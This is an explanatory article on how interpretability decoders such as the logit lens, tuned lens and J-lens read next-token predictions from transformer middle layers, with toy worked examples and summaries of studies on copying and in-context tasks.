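# How transformer layers arrive at the next token in copying, in-context patterns and small arithmetic

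## What does it mean to read a prediction from a middle layer?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and produce the probabilities only after the last one. The layers in between produce long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. In 2020, *interpreting GPT*, a post by a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist, described a way to turn those lists into words with little computation. The method takes the numbers after a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own output step. The result is the ranking of next words that the model would give if it had no more layers. The post named this method the logit lens, and a lot of later work on how predictions form inside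 transformers uses it or tries to improve on it.

The ranking is easy to produce but harder to interpret, because whether it counts as a prediction depends on how a transformer builds up the numbers behind it.

### From tokens to probabilities

A model first splits text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer ones, digits and punctuation marks. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that the 2020 post examined, has 50,257 of them. A single word can take several tokens; Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts use these methods.

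An embedding matrix then replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). The model keeps one vector per token position. Every layer adds something to that vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that position and the ones before it. It then takes the weighted average of the linearly transformed vectors from those positions and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It linearly maps the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function, and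 linearly maps the result back to the original size.

Write $h_0$ for the embedding at one position and $h_\ell$ for the vector there after layer $\ell$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the additions into a single sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

The state after layer 20 is the embedding plus forty additions, two from each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing itself. Each added vector stays there for all later layers to read unless one of them cancels it.

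After the last layer comes the output step. The model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard size. There are two common recipes, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, the choice in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The product of a row with the vector is that token's score, or logit. Finally the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

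$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token can become more probable because another token's logit falls, even if its own does not rise.

### Stopping early

The logit lens applies this output step to the state after layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation. At the last layer the formula gives the model's real output. At any earlier layer it gives a distribution that the model never computes on its own. The method needs no training, and one ordinary pass through the model yields every $h_\ell$. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which applies the lens to models that judge whether news is fake, uses exactly this form. Researchers can also read the stream halfway through a layer, between its attention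 and its MLP, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does for the task of counting characters.

A short derivation makes the assumption behind the lens visible. It comes from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, the model's true logits are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)$$

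and the logit lens is what remains when one sets the whole sum to zero. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. The later layers might add roughly the same large vector on every input, as a constant offset, and a middle state without that offset would then be unlike anything the unembedding meets in normal use. (Belrose and colleagues therefore built a corrected decoder, the tuned lens, which learns an adjustment for each layer.)

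The unembedding can make sense of a middle state mostly because each layer adds its output to a running sum. If layer 12 writes a vector that raises the score of "Paris", and no later layer cancels it, the vector remains in the final sum and raises "Paris" there too. It can be read from layer 12 onwards. Ferrando and colleagues extend this by splitting the final logits into one contribution from each attention head, one from each MLP and one from the embedding. The split is exact if the divisor in the normalisation is treated as a fixed number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a single layer's contribution its direct logit attribution.

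The 2020 post gives two further reasons, both about training. Since every layer computes its input plus a learned change, leaving the input alone is easy to learn, and there is no particular reason for a layer to switch to a different coordinate system. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Very roughly, under a squared penalty, ten steps of size 1 add up to a penalty of 10, while one step of size 10 has a penalty of 100.

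Another helpful feature of GPT-2 is that it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. According to *VISIT* (2023), this observation suggested the method. Since the matrix translates between tokens and vectors at both the bottom and the top of the stack, it is natural to try it in the middle.

### A model with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of A, B and C, a residual stream of two numbers, and no normalisation. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, −1) for C, so A's logit is the first number, B's logit is the second, and C's logit is the negative of their sum. The embedding sets the stream to (2, 0), and three layers then add (0, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 0) in turn.

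| Read after | State | Logits (A, B, C) | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0) | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Layer 1 | (2, 1) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Layer 2 | (2, 3) | 2, 3, −5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.0002 |
| Layer 3 | (1, 3) | 1, 3, −4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.0008 |

The model's answer is B. The top tokens are A, A, B, B, so B first leads at the second layer. That is accurate but coarse, because the other two layers also raised B's probability. The first layer more than doubled it and supplied a third of B's final logit. The third layer left B's logit at 3 but lowered A's, which raised B's probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

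RMSNorm without a learned scale only stretches or shrinks the vector, so it would keep the order of the tokens in each row but lower B's final probability from 0.88 to 0.69. The learned scales in real models multiply each coordinate by its own factor, which can also change the order.

A small change to this model makes the lens fail. Suppose the embedding and the first two layers use coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, so that the new model holds (y, −x) where the old one held (x, y). Its states after the embedding, layer 1 and layer 2 are (0, −2), (1, −2) and (3, −2), and the last layer adds (−2, 5) to reach (1, 3), the same final state as before. The output is therefore identical, and each earlier state carries the same information as its counterpart in the old model. But the lens now ranks C first at the embedding and A and C equally after layer 1. After layer 2, it gives A a probability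 of 0.98 and B less than 0.01, although B is the model's top prediction after the next layer.

The 2020 post makes the same argument in general terms. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and be unreadable through the lens. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate every matrix that touches the stream without changing the model's behaviour. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives this as the cause of the lens's often noisy readings from middle layers. That explanation seems slightly incomplete, because if one rotates everything, including the unembedding, the lens rotates too and its readings don't change. The readings go wrong when the middle layers use a different basis from the last layer, which the lack of a privileged basis allows but doesn't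 by itself cause.

The lens can miss an answer even without rotation. Suppose the toy stream has a third number, and every unembedding row has a zero in the third place. A layer can then store "the answer is B" in the third number, and the lens's output won't change until a later layer reads that number and writes to the second one. Real models have room for this because, as Elhage and colleagues found, embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass other information to one another. A token's low rank in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet computed it.

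### What the 2020 post found in GPT-2

Despite these possible problems, the readings from GPT-2 were surprisingly sensible. *Interpreting GPT* ran the largest version, with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at each position for every second layer.

The predictions typically began as nonsense in some very early layers, then became shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then improved, though not every position showed all these phases. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first returned "oreceptor", which completes the word "autoreceptor", and later the correct "oregressive". The lens shows how the layers approach the model's own output, which can be wrong. After "model with 175", an early top guess was "million" and the final output was a comma, but the actual text continues with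 "billion".

Looking only at the top tokens gives a narrow view, so the post also tracks the rank of the token the model finally predicts. In most cases, that token already ranked near the top by the middle layers, even where another token ranked first. This is the post's main empirical support for the idea that later layers refine a guess roughly formed in the middle of the network.

When decoded, the early states almost never looked like the input, which the author had not expected. A gradual shift from the input token to the next token across the layers would have seemed more likely. By KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, the state after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input. The post took this to mean that GPT-2 discards its input at once and works in the space of predictions from then on. That left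 unexplained how the model can copy an earlier word, as it did in the post's own examples.

Readers' comments led the author to soften the claim. The first plots compared every layer only with the final output, and because KL divergence is not a true distance, a layer's closeness to the output does not show how far it is from the input. The author then compared every layer with the input. This comparison still showed a fast jump after the input, but a much smaller one. The input token was no longer ranked first, but it often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, well above chance.

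A few months before the post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, tried nearly the same thing on BERT, an older Google model that learns to restore masked words in a sentence. Unlike GPT-2's middle layers, BERT's did decode to the input. For most of the models tested, more than 80% of the tokens were decoded correctly at every layer above the embeddings. The results probably differ because BERT is trained to predict the token at each position, while GPT-2 is trained to predict the one after it. In both models, the middle states decode to something close to the kind of token the output layer is trained to produce. Kao and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the architecture alone explains this, since the larger and smaller versions of BERT share the same additive connections and normalisation, yet their early layers differ greatly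 in how well they decode.

The lens works better on GPT-2 than on several later models. Belrose and colleagues report that it does not reliably extract plausible predictions from BLOOM, the GPT-Neo family and the smallest OPT model, among others. On one passage, it produced nothing interpretable from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo before layer 21. In BLOOM and the small OPT model, the top token was often the input token through more than half of the layers, the opposite of what the 2020 post reported.

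Later work also changes how we might interpret the "nonsense" phase. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted the lens's top tokens by frequency and found that early layers mostly returned tokens outside the thousand most common. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside that thousand, so a decoder picking more or less at random would return one of them nearly every time. The paper concludes that the lens is failing to decode those layers, which is a more natural explanation than the model favouring rare words early on. Some researchers use the lens only on later layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, reads only the last ten layers. The fake-news study relies on the upper layers because the middle ones tend to return an ordinary word where the answer should be one of two letters.

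The 2020 post calls the method a "lens" because it is one way of extracting information among others, and its author already expected the states to hold more than any ranking of tokens could show. The lens also doesn't establish that the model uses what the lens displays. Barez and colleagues call the evidence correlational because a token may be recoverable from a state without affecting what the later layers do.

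### Tasks with a known answer

These doubts are easier to handle when the experimenter knows in advance which token is right and where the model must get it from. In ordinary prose, several continuations are acceptable, so it is unclear which one to follow through the layers. Lincroft and colleagues saw this in a workshop where thirteen philosophy students tried the lens on a Llama model. The lens worked best on prompts with a single predictable next token. One student who wanted to watch a rhyme form had to rewrite the prompt because the model gave a higher probability to a more common word that didn't rhyme.

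Copying is the cleanest case. In the sequence A B C A B, the next token should be C, and the experimenter can choose C at random so that the training data can't have taught the model that C follows B. The model can then get C only from its earlier occurrence, and only attention can carry that information to the last position. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the lens applied to a twelve-layer model on this task, in which C enters the top twenty tokens at layer 6 and ranks first only at the final layer.

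Patterns set by examples in the prompt allow a different kind of control, which keeps the final word the same and changes only the examples. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" the answer is "small". If the first two pairs are instead English words and their French translations, the answer after "big:" is "grand". Any difference between the two runs must come from the examples.

The prompt for a small sum such as 27 + 15 doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to compute 42 or recall it from training. Changing one digit changes the right answer, and the new answer is easy to check. The parts of the calculation, such as the last digit and the carry, also have known values, so researchers can look for them in the states separately from the sum. The numbers need to stay small because the lens reads only one next token at a time. If a model splits 42 into "4" and "2", the reading before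 the answer can show only the "4".

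## How is the layer at which an answer appears measured, and how far does the decoder decide it?

Three common measures can give different layers for the same answer without any of them being wrong. Suppose a model has eight layers, and the logit lens ranks the right token 900th, 40th, 3rd, 1st, 2nd, 1st, 1st and 1st after layers 1 to 8. The token enters the top ten at layer 3. Its first top-1 layer, the earliest layer at which the decoder ranks it first, is layer 4. Its settling layer, the earliest layer from which it stays first up to the output, is layer 6, because another token overtakes it at layer 5.

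A rank threshold depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. With a cutoff of two instead of ten, the token would enter at layer 4 and stay in. The first top-1 layer can be a fluke, since a token may rank first at one noisy layer. The settling layer can be changed by near-ties, because it depends only on rank. The token ranks second at layer 5 whether the rival leads by 0.31 to 0.30, which hardly matters, or by 0.90 to 0.01, which is a real reversal.

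### Measures beyond rank

Probabilities and logits carry the information that ranks throw away. The toy model with the tokens A, B and C, whose answer is B, shows how differently they can behave:

| Read after | Rank of B | P(B) | Logit of B minus logit of A | KL divergence from the final output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 2.2 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 0.27 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.1 |
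| Layer 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |

The rank changes once, at layer 2. The probability also jumps there, partly because the softmax function is steepest when two tokens have nearly equal logits. The logit difference rises by 1, 2 and 1 across the three layers, so the first and last layers contribute equally. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary. However, the experimenter has to pick the competing token, and a different choice can give a different curve.

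The KL divergence in the last column compares whole distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_i p_L(i)\,\log_2\frac{p_L(i)}{p_\ell(i)}$$

Here $p_L$ is the model's real output and $p_\ell$ is the reading after layer $\ell$. This measure doesn't require choosing a token to follow, but it also doesn't show which token caused a change. In the toy model, the measure is almost zero after layer 2, although the last layer still changes the logit difference as much as the first layer did.

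For tasks with a short list of allowed answers, researchers often ignore the rest of the vocabulary and check which allowed answer scores highest. On a multiple-choice question, the letter C might rank 400th overall and still beat A, B and D. This accuracy among allowed answers can rise many layers before the answer comes near the top of the full ranking. Guessing among four letters is also right 25% of the time, far more often than guessing from the whole vocabulary. And if the decoder favours C in the middle layers regardless of the question, it will look accurate whenever C is right. In one experiment, Belrose and colleagues use a calibrated accuracy meant to correct for that kind of preference.

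All these measures also require a choice of which token to follow. If a model answers 27 + 15 with 43, one can follow 42 (the correct token) or 43 (the output token). The output token always has a settling layer, even if it is the last layer. When the model is wrong, the correct token has no settling layer, though it may still have a first top-1 layer. The two tokens are the same if one keeps only the prompts that the model answers correctly, but this discards every case where the correct token ranked first at an earlier layer and was then overtaken. KL divergence from the final output always compares a layer with what the model actually outputs, whether or not the answer is correct.

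Belrose and colleagues measure the layer at which the model's own top token settles, which they call "prediction depth". Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, instead track the true next token of the text. They count the consecutive layers, ending with the last, at which this token ranks first, and average the count over positions. A position where the model predicts the wrong token counts as zero. An average of one layer could therefore mean that nearly every position settles at the last layer, or that a tenth of the positions settle ten layers early and the model gets the rest wrong.

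Even with the measure fixed, the decoder can change the result. Belrose and colleagues computed prediction depths for Pythia 12B, an open model with many saved training checkpoints, on eleven multiple-choice tasks, using both the logit lens and their own tuned lens. They compared the depths with how late in training the model's answer to each example stopped changing, on the theory that hard examples should take both more training and more layers. On QQP, a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. Hard examples therefore tended to settle in later layers according to the tuned lens and in earlier layers according to the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of the eleven tasks, which is some evidence in its favour, but only if one accepts the theory.

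### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a trained correction before the output step:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, while the model stays frozen. Training minimises the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and this reading. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next word, training does not reward the correction for learning facts that the model lacks, and the correction learns to reproduce the model's mistakes as closely as its correct answers.

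Belrose and colleagues designed the two parts to fix two faults. The vector $b_\ell$ corrects systematic bias. Averaged over a large body of text, the logit lens gives some tokens far more probability than the final layer does, and others far less. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the KL divergence between the two averages is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger, is 0.0068 bits. Because of this bias, a token whose probability the lens overestimates everywhere will tend to reach first place too early, and one whose probability it underestimates will tend to reach it too late. Nor can one treat the sequence of readings as a belief that changes with evidence, because the direction of the change is partly known in advance.

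The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for drift, the change in the states' covariance (how the entries of the vectors vary together) from layer to layer. The further apart two layers are, the more their covariances differ. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with very high variance appear at layer 4 and hide this pattern, but the change is smooth once they are removed. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens assumes for every layer.

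With both corrections, the tuned lens gives readable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B well before layer 21, where the logit lens starts to work. It also works on BLOOM. Its perplexity is lower than the logit lens's at every layer. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about the next one. Fitting a full set of corrections takes less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

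Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same advantage in Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent networks that also add each layer's output to a running sum. But in Mamba's earliest layers, the tuned lens still returns the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Sharing the matrix can't be a sufficient explanation, because GPT-2 also shares it and its early states almost never decoded to the input.

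The training objective has a more basic problem, which the rotated version of the toy model illustrates. In that version, the logit lens wrongly gave A a probability of 0.98 after layer 2 because the vectors were rotated. A matrix that rotates them back restores the correct reading of 0.73 for B. But the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, where B has 0.88. Suppose the last layer lowers A's logit by 1 on every input. Then $b_2$ will learn to lower it too, and the tuned lens will give B 0.88 after layer 2, before the last layer has run. The tuned lens will also learn the effect of any other later step that is a linear function of the current state. Its readings therefore combine a translation of the current state with a prediction of what later layers will do, and the output doesn't show how much each contributed.

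Belrose and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed each direction from the model's own state and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the model's.

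A further test on Pythia 160M replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text, to check whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. The changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends on features the model ignores. The lens could still be forecasting the answer, since a feature that leads the model to an answer five layers later will affect both outputs.

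### The J-lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a decoder that doesn't train on the model's predictions at all. They work at Anthropic and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The decoder rests on a simple experiment in the imagination: nudge the state at one layer and position very slightly, and see how the final states move, both at that position and at all later ones. For small nudges the relationship is linear, and the matrix that describes it is the Jacobian. It has one entry for each pair of an input coordinate and an output coordinate. The J-lens uses the average of these matrices:

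$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; t \le t'}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the state at the position of the nudge, and $h_L(t')$ is the final state at the position where its effect appears. Reading a state means multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the usual output step, which gives $p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, although ten were enough to beat the other lenses on their tests. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so a nudge would reach the output unchanged.

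Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the code, unlike the formula, sums over later positions instead of averaging and leaves out the first 16 positions of each passage because their states are atypical. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues also stopped at the second-to-last layer, since including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

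The averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on how one particular prompt uses a concept. Suppose a state contains a direction that represents France. A nudge in that direction makes "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "French" more likely in a question about languages. Over many passages these specific effects mostly cancel, leaving the effect the passages share, which is to make the word "France" itself a bit more likely, now or later. The top of a J-lens reading therefore lists words that the state tends to make the model say across contexts, and the next token need not be among them. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the reading over a range of layers, and the expected word ending replaced it only in the final layers.

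Gurnee and colleagues give depths as percentages and sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so a depth such as layer 38 (38% of the way through the model) is accurate to about four percentage points. Before roughly layer 38, the readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From there to about layer 92, the scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the top word tends to persist from one position to the next. In the last few layers, the readings become the next-token prediction, and all three lenses agree.

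One experiment that doesn't use the J-lens suggests that the model's processing changes near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This doesn't show that earlier layers hold nothing the model could put into words, and the paper leaves open whether the lack of readable J-lens output in early layers comes from the model or from the lens.

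### Does the tuned lens skip ahead?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. In their example, the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens returns "color" in the early part of its working range, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens returns fragments below layer 58 and then also shows "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens returns "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers. The first layer at which "red" ranks top-1 is therefore much earlier under the tuned lens than under the other two.

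Their explanation is that early states reveal the category of the answer, here a colour, and the tuned lens then fills in the most likely member of that category. If so, the early "red" is partly a lucky guess. One could test this by asking the same question about another planet, since a guess based only on the category should still be "red".

They also found that in the first third of the model, the trained correction's matrix $A_\ell$ is close to the identity, and nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens comes from $b_\ell$. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, the tuned lens's better predictions at those depths carry almost no extra information about the prompt. This seems to me the more serious problem for anyone trying to identify the layer at which an answer appears, because it applies to ordinary text and not only to prompts with hidden steps.

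The systematic comparison used six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts and measured whether each lens ranked the concept near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial on the others, which included sums with several steps. The tuned lens came last. The J-lens also did better in interventions on the two-step questions, where removing its direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either other lens.

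This comparison favours the J-lens by design, because the concepts to find were never the model's output, which is what the tuned lens is trained to find. When the lenses are scored on agreement with the model's final prediction, the order reverses. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's low agreement as desirable, which is reasonable for seeing intermediate steps, but it is a serious drawback for measuring when the next token takes the lead.

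### What the average Jacobian approximates

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and the J-lens causal. The mathematical analysis by Yan and colleagues, from August 2026, complicates that contrast. Let $h$ be a middle state and $y = f(h)$ the average of the present and later final states. The best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

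This is an ordinary regression, and nothing about it is causal. Yan and colleagues show that if $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ exactly. The proof uses integration by parts to turn the average slope of $f$ into an average of $f$ times the slope of the log density:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla \log p(h)^{\top}\big]$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the slope of the log density is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and substituting it gives the regression formula.

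The average slope and the regression slope can differ when $h$ isn't Gaussian. For example, if $h$ is a single number with mean $\mu$ and $f(h) = h^2$, the average slope is $2\mu$, but the regression slope is $2\mu$ plus the third central moment of $h$ divided by its variance. The extra term is zero for a Gaussian but not for a skewed distribution. Approximating a curve with any straight line adds a second error. Yan and colleagues measured both errors on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that they shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. This may explain the noise in early layers, since too much nonlinear computation lies between them and the output. The result supports the view that the lens fails in those layers, but it can't show that they contained anything to read.

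The theorem doesn't fully remove the distinction between cause and correlation. It treats the final states as a function of one middle state, but in a transformer they also depend on the states at other positions, which later attention heads can read. A regression on one state will pick up whatever that state has in common with its neighbours, while the Jacobian holds the neighbours fixed. The J-lens also has no counterpart to $b_\ell$, so it can't gain from a constant guess.

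Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself, and others involve a few positions that influence, or depend on, many others. The choice of pairs affects how early the answer appears. With the original J-lens, the true next token ranked first for an average of 0.94 layers at the end of the model. Leaving out each position's effect on itself lowered this to 0.63, and keeping only the fifth of the pairs with the largest effects raised it to 1.00. Keeping only that fifth also made intermediate concepts visible in more places. Yan and colleagues call the paper a work in progress and tested only one model, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

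### Limits of the J-lens

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can show only concepts that fit into a single token, and "blackmail" appears as "black". It also returns an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues say that some readings make no sense to them even within the working range, and that they have no principled definition of where intermediate content ends and preparation of the output begins. Petrowitsch and colleagues had a related problem when they used the lens to decode differences between the weights of two models: the same unrelated tokens came up at many layers.

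J-lens readings of numbers need particular caution. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept's J-lens direction for another's and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. At normal strength, this worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Either the model handles small numbers mostly outside what the J-lens reads, or it represents them along directions other than those of the number tokens.

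The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, addresses some of the noise. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and weights the clusters so that the lens shows known intermediate steps on a set of practice tasks. This may well give clearer readings, but it brings back a trained component, and the training favors showing intermediate steps.

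### What each decoder can date

The logit lens shows the layer at which a token ranks first when the model's output matrix is applied to the hidden state. The lens adds no trained part that could supply the answer itself, so if an otherwise unlikely token ranks first in an early layer, that is fairly good evidence that the information is already present there. If the token ranks first only in a late layer, the model may have computed the answer late, or it may have computed it earlier and only later converted it into a form the output matrix can read. A linear probe trained to read one quantity, such as a sum, can sometimes find it in states where the lens still ranks its token low.

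The tuned lens removes some of that delay, but it identifies the layer at which a linear rule can predict the final output from the state, which can be before any layer has worked out the answer. If the tuned lens finds a token ten layers before the logit lens does, the gap could be translation time, forecasting, or both, and we can't tell which from the readings alone. Activation patching can help, because it involves replacing the state at a given layer and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

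Within its working range, the J-lens is better for seeing which concepts are active on the way to an answer. The first layer at which it ranks the next token first is hard to interpret, because the lens mixes effects on the current token with effects on later ones, and a word can rank first long before the model would output it.

None of the three decoders establishes that the model uses the information the decoder displays, or that the model lacks the information it doesn't display. Gurnee and colleagues give examples of both limits. In one, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with a fixed line width. The model broke the lines at about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length, yet number tokens were almost entirely absent from the J-lens readings. They appeared when the researchers asked for the length or for the first letter of the number.

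In the opposite case, the experimenters used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. The experimenters then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model now called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

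## When a model copies text from its prompt, where does the copied token appear, and why there?

When a model copies a word from its prompt, the logit lens usually shows the word only in the second half of the layers, and sometimes only in the last few. Part of this delay is real, because the state at the predicting position may not contain the word until an attention head copies it there from its earlier occurrence. The rest probably comes from the lens, since in at least one model some heads seem to deliver the word before the lens can show it.

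### The "plasma" prompt

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave the 48-layer GPT-2 a prompt that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and whose second sentence opens with "Other times, when people say". At this second "say", the model correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks poorly until near the end and reaches first place only in the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the prompt repeats "when people say" word for word, so simply continuing the repetition would have given the answer.

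At the first "plasma", by contrast, the model has to predict what follows "plasma", yet the lens keeps ranking "plasma" itself unusually high through the layers, while most input tokens fade much faster. The post suggests that early layers may preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them. But in a passage about GPT-3, "G" and "PT" were not well preserved, even though the name had not appeared before. Three commas in that passage also had very different trajectories, so the token alone doesn't determine how well it is preserved.

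Nostalgebraist also considered whether the model might store "plasma" more indirectly, as a prediction of the kind of word that follows it, but objected that each layer would then have to learn its own way of converting the prediction back into the word. If the model stored words this way, early readings should also look like naive guesses at the next word, but they are just as often nonsense such as "Garland".

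The post's other copying example is a text stuck in a loop, repeating itself exactly. Even after several repetitions, the readings follow the pattern only in the upper half of the network.

These readings all come from single prompts on a 2019 model and from one decoder, so they can't establish the depth at which a copied token typically appears. The two "plasma" readings are consistent because they were taken at different positions. The word is readable where it occurs in the prompt but not where the model has to predict it.

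### Copying in larger samples and later models

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested copying on 10,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Each prompt states a falsehood and then starts to repeat it, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple", and it ranks the copied word higher in 96% of the prompts. At the last position, the logits of both words grow from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end. They stay close for the first five layers, after which the copied word's logit is higher by a growing margin.

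A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed that the two words hardly compete in the first five layers of GPT-2 small. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the layers up to about the 17th had little effect on either word's logit. So in both models, the copied word starts to win near the middle layers. However, these results compare the copied word with only one chosen alternative, and it could take until a later layer to become the top prediction across the full vocabulary.

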